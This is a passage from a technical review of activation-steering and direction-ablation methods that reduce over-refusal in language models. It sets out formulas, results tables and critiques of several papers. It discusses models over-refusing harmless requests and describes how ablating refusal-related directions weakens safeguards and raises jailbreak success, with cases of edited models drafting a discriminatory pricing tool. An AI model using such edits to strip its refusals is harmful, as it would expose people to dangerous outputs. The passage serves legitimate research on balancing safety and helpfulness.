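Wang and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the shared part before ablating anything. This is called orthogonalisation, because it leaves a vector at right angles (orthogonal) to the refusal direction. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 128 pseudo-harmful prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. Keep only pseudo-harmful and harmful prompts that the model is likely to refuse (a refusal score above zero).
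2. At every layer and closing token, compute a refusal direction (harmful minus harmless) and a false-refusal vector (pseudo-harmful minus harmless).
3. Subtract from each false-refusal vector its component along the refusal direction from the same layer and token.
4. Discard any vector whose ablation shifts the model's first-word probabilities by a KL divergence of more than 0.2, which is twice the limit that Arditi and colleagues allowed. From the rest, pick the one whose ablation lowers the refusal score most on 32 further pseudo-harmful prompts.
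5. Ablate that one vector at every layer and token, or build the ablation into the weights.

The third step has a setting, λ, for how much of the shared part to subtract:

w′ = w − λ(w · u)u

Here w is the false-refusal vector and u is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Setting λ = 1 performs the full subtraction, while λ = 0 leaves w unchanged.

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the false-refusal vector is (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so λ = 1 leaves (0, 0.6) and λ = 0.5 leaves (0.4, 0.6). Suppose also that a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 1), which extends 5 units along the refusal direction. The table shows what remains of this activation after ablating each version of the vector. Ablation ignores the vector's length.

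| λ | Vector to ablate | Activation afterwards | Left along the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.3, −1.8) | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | (3, −2) | 3 |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | (5, 0) | 5 |

With full orthogonalisation, both the harmful prompt and a pseudo-harmful prompt would keep all of their refusal component. If the refusal direction alone controlled refusal, the edit would do nothing. One possible explanation for why it has an effect is that refusal involves more than one direction, as Joad and colleagues argue. Another is that the real procedure is more complicated than the example, because the refusal direction differs from layer to layer.

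In Llama-3-8B, the most effective refusal directions came from layer 13, while the most effective false-refusal vectors came mostly from layer 24 once λ reached 0.6. A vector from layer 24 is orthogonal to the refusal direction at that layer, but it is ablated at every layer and is not guaranteed to be orthogonal to the refusal direction at layer 13. The edit can therefore still remove some of the refusal signal at other layers. This may partly explain why it works, but it also means that refusal of harmful prompts is less protected than orthogonality at layer 24 would imply.

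On Llama-2-7B, ablating the orthogonalised vector left compliance with harmful prompts at 3.1%, close to the original 2.3%. Compliance on the OR-Bench prompts rose to 65.6%, but orthogonalising the vector to protect the refusal direction made this gain about 40% smaller than with the raw vector.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also supports this step. It removed the part that lay along the refusal direction from steering vectors for two behaviours in Qwen models of several sizes. At every model size, this reduced the vectors' effect on the success rates of two jailbreaks. Some effect remained, so overlap with the refusal direction explains only part of the damage steering does to safety.

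### What λ does to ambiguous requests

Full orthogonalisation (λ = 1) makes the edited model cautious about anything that shares features with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With λ = 1, the model still refused, saying that it wasn't safe or hygienic. With λ = 0.8, it offered to help but warned that cutting off a fish's head can harm the fish's health. With λ = 0.6, it gave ordinary kitchen instructions.

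The same value of λ applies to every request, so changing it makes the model stricter or looser overall but can't target particular topics. At λ = 0.6, the value that fixed the fish question, Llama-2-7B also began to outline a browser extension that would charge online shoppers different prices according to their gender, ethnicity and apparent income. Most providers would want the model to refuse that request, and at λ = 0.8 it had done so, calling the request illegal.

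Wang and colleagues recommend keeping λ between 0.8 and 1 for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, whose compliance with harmful prompts rises quickly as λ falls. At lower values, Llama-2-13B complied with substantially more pseudo-harmful prompts but still with few harmful ones. They suggest that heavy safety training had made this model refuse so much that lowering λ affects the borderline prompts first. That is plausible, but Llama-2-70B refused about as many of the OR-Bench prompts, and they don't report the same comparison for it.

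λ is also a less smooth control than the formula implies. The choice of the best vector comes after orthogonalisation, so a new value of λ can move the selected vector to a different layer and token. A provider who changes λ would need to test the model again on harmful prompts instead of assuming that a small change has a small effect.

### Results in five models

The main experiment used full orthogonalisation on five chat models from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Each cell gives the value before and after the edit. The first five columns of figures are compliance rates in per cent, which should be high in the first three columns and low in the next two. MMLU tests general knowledge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower perplexity is better.

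| Model | OR-Bench, hard | XSTest, 66 hard questions | OKTest | Harmful prompts | JailbreakBench | MMLU | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 5 → 5 | 52.9 → 52.1 | 38.4 → 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 4 → 6 | 66.9 → 66.7 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 3 → 5 | 47.6 → 47.2 | 11.6 → 11.8 |
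| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 2 → 4 | 53.6 → 53.3 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 5 → 5 | 63.8 → 63.4 | 6.9 → 6.9 |

Every model answered more of the OR-Bench prompts after the edit, with little loss of knowledge or fluency. The edit removed 60% of Llama-2-7B's over-refusals on that set, but only between 22% and 34% of the other models'.

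The gains were also smaller on test sets other than OR-Bench. Averaged over the five models, compliance rose by 26 points on OR-Bench, 12 on XSTest and 2 on OKTest. The false-refusal vector came from OR-Bench prompts, so it probably captures some features specific to those prompts. Four of the five models started between 59% and 67% compliance on OKTest, so lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small gain there.

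The models answered too few harmful prompts to conclude much about any one model. The harmful set had 128 prompts, so the doubling in Llama-3-8B was a change from about four answered prompts to about eight. Taken together, the results suggest that refusal of harmful requests did weaken slightly. Average compliance rose from 2.4% to 3.4% on the harmful prompts and from 3.8% to 5% on JailbreakBench, where no model became stricter.

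For comparison, Wang and colleagues also gave the unedited models Llama-2's default system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers. With this prompt, the models complied with almost no harmful prompts, but Llama-3-8B answered only 0.7% of the OR-Bench prompts and scored 8 points lower on a set of science questions. They didn't report results with the system prompt and the ablation together, which is a gap because a deployed model usually has a system prompt, and Arditi and colleagues found that this same prompt greatly changed the effect of ablation in Llama-2-7B.

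Another approach is to ablate the false-refusal vector and then add back some of the refusal direction. This made Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B safer, but they refused more pseudo-harmful prompts and did worse on general tests except TruthfulQA. Gemma-7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.5 to 90.0 at one setting. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had become more conservative and more likely to decline, which raises scores on this test.

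### How far to trust the compliance figures

The paper gives two figures for Llama-2-7B's compliance on XSTest after the edit, 57.6% where it introduces the method and 42.4% in the main results. The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap. Compliance before the edit is 13.6% in both places, which suggests that both used the same 66 questions, picked because Llama-2-7B was especially likely to refuse them. The scoring doesn't explain it either, because both tables use phrase matching for harmless prompts. The main results use the trained classifier WildGuard only for harmful ones.

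The two figures add up to exactly 100%, and correspond to 38 and 28 of the 66 questions. One of them is most likely a refusal rate printed as a compliance rate. The edit helped whichever figure is correct, and 42.4% is the safer one to use.

Phrase matching is a bigger concern than the misprint because it classifies a reply by its opening words. At λ = 0.8, Llama-2-7B refused to write the discriminatory pricing extension, but its reply began with an offer to help, so phrase matching would count it as compliance. It would also count the answer about the fish's health as a success.

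The method is especially prone to this error because it selects its vector by a similar measure. The refusal score depends only on the first word of the reply, so the method could select a vector that suppresses the usual opening of a refusal without changing what follows. Wang and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found that phrase matching caught most refusals of pseudo-harmful prompts. The strongest evidence that the improvement is real comes from a comparison with another method, in which two human annotators judged Llama-2-7B's replies.

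### The comparison with SCANS

The other method, SCANS (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024), classifies each prompt and then steers the model towards or away from refusal. Wang and colleagues ran their own method on XSTest and took the figures for SCANS from its paper. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, and its figures for SCANS and the unedited model come from the same paper.

| | Safe questions answered (%) | Unsafe questions answered (%) | Change in MMLU | Change in perplexity |
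| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 42.0 | 0 | | |
| Orthogonalised ablation | 85.2 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| SCANS | 90.8 | 6.5 | −6.7 | +1.56 |

The 85.2% is much higher than the earlier XSTest figures because this comparison uses all 250 safe questions, not only the 66 hard ones. SCANS answered about 14 more safe questions than the ablated model, but it also answered 13 of the 200 unsafe ones, while the ablated model answered none. Ablation did better here for a provider that cares about both refusing safe questions and answering unsafe ones.

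However, SCANS looks worse on Llama-2-7B than on Llama-2-13B, where it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues also correctly list increased running time and memory use as drawbacks of SCANS, but the increases are small. Cao and colleagues measured a drop from 40.6 to 39.6 tokens per second and about 1% more memory use.

On OR-Bench's hard subset, SCANS raised Llama-2-7B's compliance from 8.9% to 39.8%, and the model still refused all the toxic prompts. Ablation reached 65.6% on its own sample of that subset, but its vector was computed from the same collection. This gave it an advantage over SCANS, which took its vectors from AdvBench and TruthfulQA.

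The comparison contains copying errors. It lists SCANS as answering 91.8% of the safe questions, but the original refusal rate of 9.2% implies 90.8%. It also lists a third method, SafeDecoding, as answering 75.2% of them, but Cao and colleagues report that SafeDecoding refused 75.6%. The second error confuses refusal with compliance, which would also explain the two XSTest figures.

### Tests on newer models

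All five models in the original experiment date from 2023 or 2024. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models, as a baseline for its own method. The table again shows figures before and after the edit, and its last column is accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

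| Model | OR-Bench, hard | XSTest, safe | Harmful prompts | JailbreakBench | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 76.6 | 85.2 → 93.9 | 10.7 → 14.6 | 10 → 11 | 31.8 → 30.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5 → 95.8 | 94.6 → 94.8 | 61.5 → 62.9 | 49 → 51 | 38.8 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 → 77.6 | 95.6 → 96.4 | 28.3 → 30.1 | 12 → 13 | 54.8 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 96.0 | 20.1 → 25.1 | 14 → 16 | 56.0 → 55.2 |

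The edit affected Llama-3.1-8B much as it had the older Llama models, with a large gain on OR-Bench and a modest rise in harmful answers. The Qwen3 models barely improved. The smallest had almost no over-refusal to remove, but Qwen3-8B had refused a quarter of the OR-Bench prompts, and the edit removed only about a tenth of those refusals.

Going by the test sizes Jiang and colleagues list, the edit made Qwen3-14B answer about four more of the 264 harmless OR-Bench prompts and about 26 more of the 512 harmful prompts. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful prompts than these tests do, but the benefit still seems too small for a provider to accept the edit.

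The team that reported these results has a rival method, so it had less reason to find the best settings for this one. It also detected refusals by matching set phrases. The Llama-2-7B row looks more like results carried over from the original paper than an independent replication, because every starting value that appears in both papers is identical and most of the edited values are within 0.2 points of the originals.

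In a new test, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MATH fell from 14.6% to 9.4%, a loss of more than a third of its correct answers. The newer models lost only 0.6 to 1.6 points. The original tests of general ability, which rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and predicting existing text, had not picked up Llama-2-7B's loss. The limit on side effects in the selection step also checks only the first word of a reply, so it could easily miss damage that builds up over a long calculation.

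Jiang and colleagues also measured a slowdown, from 1.60 to 1.78 seconds per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. They presumably applied the ablation while the model was running, since building it into the weights adds no delay.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

In the original experiment, Wang and colleagues used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests in plain wording, without any jailbreaks, and they didn't test whether the edited models had become easier to attack.

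Steering a model away from over-refusal can make it easier to jailbreak. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested several steering methods. The steered models mostly still refused plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often on all of them. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 35% to 55% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on the method. Attack success rose by 20% to 30% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 17% to 27% on a small Gemma and 8% to 16% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which was the most resistant before steering. In general, the more a method reduced over-refusal, the more it weakened resistance to jailbreaks.

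A blunt request for a bomb recipe probably produces a strong refusal signal, so the model still refuses after losing some of it. Many jailbreaks have already weakened that signal, so a small further loss could make the model answer. Orthogonalisation should limit the loss because it is designed to spare the refusal direction, but only a test with real attacks could show by how much.

The nearest available test reverses the idea, adding a refusal vector to increase refusals. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to make models refuse more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless questions. As one baseline, they adapted Wang and colleagues' method, removing the part of the refusal vector associated with false refusals and adding the rest to the model's activations. They compared this with adding their own refusal vector unaltered. They tested seven kinds of jailbreak on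 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Vector added | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapted | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unaltered | 100 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapted | 80.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unaltered | 100 | 71.6 |
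| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adapted | 42.1 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unaltered | 99.4 | 6.0 |

Separating the two kinds of refusal seems to have helped a great deal on Llama. The model still answered 62% of the safe questions, compared with 4% with the unaltered vector, and refused most of the attacks. Gemma answered slightly more safe questions than before, but it let through more than half of the jailbreaks. On Qwen, the adapted vector stopped fewer attacks than the unaltered one, and the model answered hardly any more safe questions. Some of these differences may come from how strongly the researchers applied each vector, since applying a vector more weakly would also stop fewer attacks and cause fewer refusals of harmless questions.

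## Does over-refusal have a single direction of its own?

Ablating one orthogonalised vector makes sense only if over-refusals share a feature that justified refusals lack. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem argue that they share no such feature. On their account, wrongly refusing to translate a sentence and wrongly refusing to judge its sentiment involve different internal representations, so each task needs a separate correction.

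Their main evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt combined a text with one of five tasks: translation, sentiment analysis, rephrasing, decryption, or answering a question from a supplied passage. The texts ranged from everyday Alpaca instructions to harmful requests from JailbreakBench. One prompt was a request to translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. The researchers regard translation as harmless whatever the text, so they count a refusal here as over-refusal.

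### Task clusters

At layer 12, the last-token activations grouped mainly by task, with a silhouette score of 0.45. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. Within a task, the split between answered and refused prompts scored at most 0.17, in a later layer. The over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task, not in a refusal region of their own.

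The researchers also computed an over-refusal direction, the mean activation on wrongly refused prompts minus the mean on harmless prompts that the model answered. At layer 17, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. They also found that it took more principal components (directions chosen to account for as much of the variation as possible) to cover 80% of the variation for over-refused prompts than for correctly refused ones.

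Neither result is strong evidence against a single vector. A cosine of 0.41 supports orthogonalisation, because subtracting the part shared with the refusal direction would leave 91% of the vector's length. The component count reflects everything that varies among the prompts, including their subject matter, not only whatever makes the model refuse. Arguing against a single vector requires evidence that the over-refusal direction changes from task to task.

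The original data contain only 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. The other tasks produced none, so only two tasks can be compared. Maskey, Dras and Naseem therefore added seven tasks, for a total of 3,725 prompts and 233 over-refusals. Llama wrongly refused 37% of the harmless translation prompts, 28% of the sentiment prompts and 24% of requests to pick out keywords, but under 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words. The task clearly affects how often the model refuses. This could be because each task has its own over-refusal direction, but a task could also just move every prompt closer to the same boundary or further from it.

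A better test is to compute a direction for each task and measure how much of the set a single direction can account for. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Over-refusal directions | Correct-refusal directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3 | 73.5 |

The Llama results fit the theory, with a gap of 33 points. In Qwen and Gemma the gap is 4 and 6 points, and a single direction accounts for most of the over-refusal set. The overall over-refusal and refusal directions were also closer in this comparison, with a cosine of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that they established the over-refusal half of their claim only on Llama.

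Even the gap in Llama could be partly noise, because over-refusal directions averaged over about a dozen prompts each could look different even if the true directions were the same. In the larger dataset, Llama had 12 over-refusals when drafting messages, 11 when continuing a text and 17 when replying in a conversation, compared with 59, 56 and 63 correct refusals. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) computed steering vectors for Llama-2-7B from samples of different sizes. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied so much that they hid real differences between types of prompt. With 200 to 500, repeated samples gave nearly identical vectors, with cosines above 0.99.

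### The intervention test

Maskey, Dras and Naseem also tried to reduce over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B by ablating the ordinary refusal direction, and compared this with SafeConstellations, a method from the same group that steers differently for each task. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

| | No intervention | Refusal direction ablated | Task-specific steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
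| Over-refusal | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 65 | 20 | 30 |

The researchers score each method by dividing its reduction in over-refusal by its reduction in correct refusal. Ablation scores 30/45 = 0.67 and task-specific steering scores 55/35 = 1.57. The researchers label these reductions as percentages, but they are percentage points, and the two rates start from different levels. A method that eliminated all refusals would score 55/65 = 0.85, which is higher than ablation's score.

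Ablation removed 55% of the model's original over-refusals and 69% of its correct refusals, while task-specific steering removed all of the over-refusals and 54% of the correct refusals. Steering is the better method, but the steered model refused only 30% of the requests it should refuse, a rate few providers would accept.

This test also can't show that over-refusal lacks a direction of its own, because the researchers ablated the refusal direction, not the over-refusal direction. Wang and colleagues had already found that ablating the refusal direction removes justified refusals, so they orthogonalised a different vector. The comparison didn't include their method, which would have been the natural competitor.

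### How SafeConstellations works

*SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for services that run the same few tasks repeatedly, such as sorting customer reviews by sentiment. A developer first runs the model on example prompts for each task, and GPT-4o labels each reply as an answer or a refusal. For each task, the method averages the last-token activations at every layer, separately for answered and refused prompts. Subtracting the refused average from the answered average gives a direction from refusing to answering within that task. The method keeps the five layers where this difference is largest relative to the spread of the two groups.

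When a new prompt arrives, the method takes four steps:

1. Compare the prompt's activations with the stored averages and choose the best-matching task.
2. Leave the model alone if the match scores below 0.85, or if the developer hasn't listed the task as harmless.
3. Otherwise, choose up to four layers where the prompt is closest to the refused average, relative to its distance from the answered average.
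4. At those layers, push the activation x towards answering.

x′ = x + λ(a − b) / ‖a − b‖

The strength λ increases with the activation's similarity to a refusal, the confidence of the match, and the depth of the layer.

The published formula for matching a task averages cos(x, a) − cos(x, b) over layers, which measures how much more a prompt resembles the task's answered prompts than its refused ones. Prompts that the model is about to refuse should therefore score low, but those are the prompts that need steering. The score also can't reach 0.85 unless a and b are at least 50 degrees apart, which is unlikely when the two groups overlap as much as these do. Maskey and colleagues report steering 85.4% of samples with their best configuration, so their code probably computes something else.

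They tested the method on 270 prompts. The single-task rows cover only the tasks each model refused most. All figures are over-refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Prompts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 17.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Translation | 46.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment analysis | 36.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | All | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Decryption | 63.3 | 43.3 |

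On Llama, this reduced over-refusals from 48 to 13. In one case, the steered model translated into Spanish an instruction to promote body shaming and added a note about the context. Scores on a sample of MMLU questions were unchanged, at 46.57% for Llama and 28.42% for Qwen. This suggests that the method correctly never steered on those questions, but it doesn't show that steering is harmless when it does happen.

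Task-specific vectors seem to help. When the researchers dropped them and steered strongly at fixed layers, over-refusal in Llama still fell to 7.0%, but the MMLU score dropped by about three points and some replies became garbled or repetitive. However, the full method also has a gate, chooses layers for each prompt and varies the strength, so separate task directions don't explain all of its advantage.

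Maskey and colleagues don't report how often the steered models refused harmful requests. The fall from 65% to 30% in the later study is the only measurement, and it is surprising for a method that should leave harmful requests alone. The likeliest reason is that the gate recognises the task and not the harm. The later study's sample counts include 66 correct refusals within translation and sentiment analysis, two tasks on the list where the method steers towards answering. (Those counts have a problem of their own, since the correct refusals add up to 104 and the printed total is 75.)

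### Do different directions have different effects?

Braun and colleagues used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering a different behaviour or attitude, such as whether an assistant agrees to changes in its goals. They didn't test whether refusal directions diverge between subsets of refusal data, though Maskey, Dras and Naseem cite them as evidence that the directions do diverge.

More generally, Braun and colleagues found that adding a steering vector moved about a third of samples in the wrong direction, and up to half in some datasets. Steering worked best when the examples used to build a vector all differed in roughly the same direction. If over-refused translations and over-refused sentiment prompts differ from answered ones in unrelated directions, a vector averaged over both should work badly, as the task-dependence theory predicts. But vectors built from the same examples in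 different prompt formats had cosines as low as 0.07 and still steered about equally well, so a low cosine between two vectors is poor evidence that they do different things.

Joad and colleagues computed directions from subsets of refusal data covering 11 kinds of refusal, including over-refusal on XSTest. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. By that standard, the cosine of 0.41 between over-refusal and correct refusal in Llama-3.1-8B is unremarkable. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless prompts. This is a weak test of whether the directions differ, because a strong enough push would produce near-total refusal whatever finer differences exist between them.

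Ablation is more relevant to reducing over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues ablated one direction.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Safety refusals (WildGuard data) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

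In Qwen, removing the over-refusal direction destroyed most of the justified refusals, so the raw direction is not specific to over-refusal. The direction from safety refusals barely worked in Gemma either, so the 4% there is weak evidence of specificity. The mixture worked on all three models, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a large component.

Different kinds of refusal may share a component and still be separately controllable. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with self-reference refusals, which concern the model itself, in Gemma-2-9B. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, and ablating each one mainly reduced its own kind of refusal. This result makes a separate over-refusal direction more plausible, although neither kind is over-refusal.

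### Two kinds of harmless prompt

The orthogonalised vector that Wang and colleagues computed from OR-Bench prompts transferred to XSTest, but only weakly to OKTest. This may not contradict the task-dependence theory, because the two groups of researchers used different kinds of prompts. Wang and colleagues used harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill the lights in a room, while Maskey, Dras and Naseem mostly used harmless tasks applied to alarming or harmful text.

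Nearly every prompt in the Wang experiments asks the model directly for information or help, so the task hardly varies. Both sets of results are compatible with a single vector that works on these direct requests but fails on translation. However, the weak transfer to OKTest suggests that one vector doesn't cover even direct requests very well.

People also disagree about whether the second kind of refusal is a mistake. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) count it as a failure when a model translates material such as instructions for making weapons, because a professional code of ethics requires translators to turn such material down. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, and translation led to harmful output for 51% of the texts on average. Llama 3 did best by their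 measure, with harmful output on an average of 0.18 of the nine tasks per text. The SafeConstellations team set out to remove similar caution from Llama-3.1.

Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal probably depends on the task. Labelling a threat as "negative" gives a user nothing dangerous, and a moderation service needs the model to do it, but translating working instructions for chlorine gas could help someone make the gas. A method that treats refusals of both tasks as errors will look more successful than it should.

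### An experiment that could settle it

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good choice because it shows the strongest task dependence, and Jiang, Ou and colleagues found that ablating an orthogonalised vector reduced its over-refusal on OR-Bench. Researchers would need at least 200 over-refused prompts for each of several tasks, plus 200 direct questions from OR-Bench that people have agreed in advance the model should answer. They could then compute one orthogonalised vector per task and one from all the prompts together, and ablate each in the same way, with no gate, so that only the choice of vector differs.

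The comparison would be fair only if the model refused equally many harmful requests with each vector, so the researchers should tune λ separately for each one. Those requests should include jailbreaks, because *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* found that they succeeded more often after steering.

They should also split each task's prompts in half and compute a vector from each half, to measure how much two vectors differ by chance. If vectors from different tasks differ no more than that, and the pooled vector fixes as many over-refusals as the task-specific ones, then a single direction is enough. If each vector works only on its own task, Maskey, Dras and Naseem are right, and a provider would have to identify the task before correcting the refusal.

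## Can the model be steered differently for each prompt?

Adding the refusal direction with the same strength on every prompt makes a model more likely to refuse harmless questions as well as harmful ones. Several methods instead test each prompt first, then decide whether to steer, which way and how strongly. On open models, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the best of these methods block most jailbreaks while the model still answers most harmless questions. But they all have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and steering can't correct mistakes made at that step.

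### What a constant push costs

Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction is above 5. A jailbreak has a projection of 2, and a question about killing a Python process has a projection of 4. To stop the jailbreak, a defender has to add more than 3, which raises the Python question above 7. Adding the same amount to every prompt keeps the Python question's projection higher than the jailbreak's, so the model can't refuse the jailbreak without also refusing the harmless question.

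Constant steering can also damage abilities unrelated to refusal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32 out of 24,576. The researchers had the model refuse a request for a Molotov cocktail manual and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They chose the one that raised refusals most reliably, then held it at a fixed high value on every prompt.

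The table gives percentages. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| | No steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
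| Safe XSTest questions refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the knowledge and mathematics tests, so refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. The model got more questions wrong, and on multiple-choice questions it picked C far more often than any other letter. Holding an unrelated feature for Western philosophy at a high value could do even more damage. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The problem therefore seems to be this kind of steering in general, not refusal in particular. The researchers suggested steering only when a prompt calls for it.

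Ordinary refusal vectors can be just as damaging. When Sheng and colleagues added one to every prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 96% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 79% to zero in Gemma-2-9B. Researchers still have to limit the steering strength for this reason. *PatchBench* (2026) used the strength that produced the most refusals without degrading the meaning of the replies too much.

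### Pushing towards or away from refusal

SCANS, a method by Cao and colleagues, steers the model towards refusal on prompts the method classifies as harmful and away from refusal on all others. It did slightly worse than orthogonalised ablation on Llama-2-7B.

Because the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect a coming refusal instead of actual harm, SCANS appends an agreeable word such as "Sure" and measures how the activation changes. The rule has four steps:

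1. Subtract the activation after "Sure" from the activation at the end of the prompt.
2. Compare this difference with the average difference for 64 known harmful prompts, using cosine similarity.
3. Average the similarity over the middle and later layers to get a score s.
4. If s is below a threshold, subtract the refusal vector from the activations in the middle layers. Otherwise, add it.

x′ = x − αr if s < threshold, and x′ = x + αr otherwise

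SCANS cut refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 32.5% to 7.8%, and refusals on OKTest from 28.1% to 1.8%, averaged over two Llama-2 and two Vicuna models. Refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions also fell, from 96.4% to 92.9%. With SCANS, the newer Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused fewer safe questions and more unsafe ones. The harmful test prompts were plain requests, so these results don't show how SCANS handles jailbreaks.

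For Llama-2-7B, the paper also gives the accuracy of the classifier on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions. The classifier caught 95% of the unsafe questions, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. That works out at 10 misses and about 27 false alarms. The steered model's errors are nearly the same:

| | Classifier's errors | Steered model's errors | Unsteered model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
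| Unsafe questions | 10 classified as harmless | 13 answered | 0 answered |
| Safe questions | 27 classified as harmful | 23 refused | 145 refused |

SCANS removed most of the false refusals, but it also missed some of the 200 unsafe questions and steered the model to answer them. The unsteered model had refused all 200.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.75, the model refused 9.2% of the safe questions and 93.5% of the unsafe ones. At 0.70, it refused 33.2% and 99.5%, and at 0.80 it refused 3.6% and 71%. SCANS also has no neutral setting, so it steers even ordinary knowledge questions toward or away from refusal. This may explain the drop in Llama-2-7B's MMLU score.

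### Switching the push on and off

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, leaves the model alone unless a prompt meets a condition. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to test the prompt and another to cause the refusal. If c is the condition vector and v is the refusal vector, the rule is:

x′ = x + αv if cos(x, projection of x onto c) > θ, and x′ = x otherwise

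This similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between x and c, except that in practice the method first passes the projection through a function that squashes large values. A search sets the layer, the threshold θ, and whether to steer when the similarity is above or below θ. For Hermes 2 Pro (8 billion parameters), the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

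To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with Alpaca instructions. They tested the method on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, which uses the same categories, and 500 other Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of each set that the model refused before and after they applied the method.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
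| --- | --- | --- |
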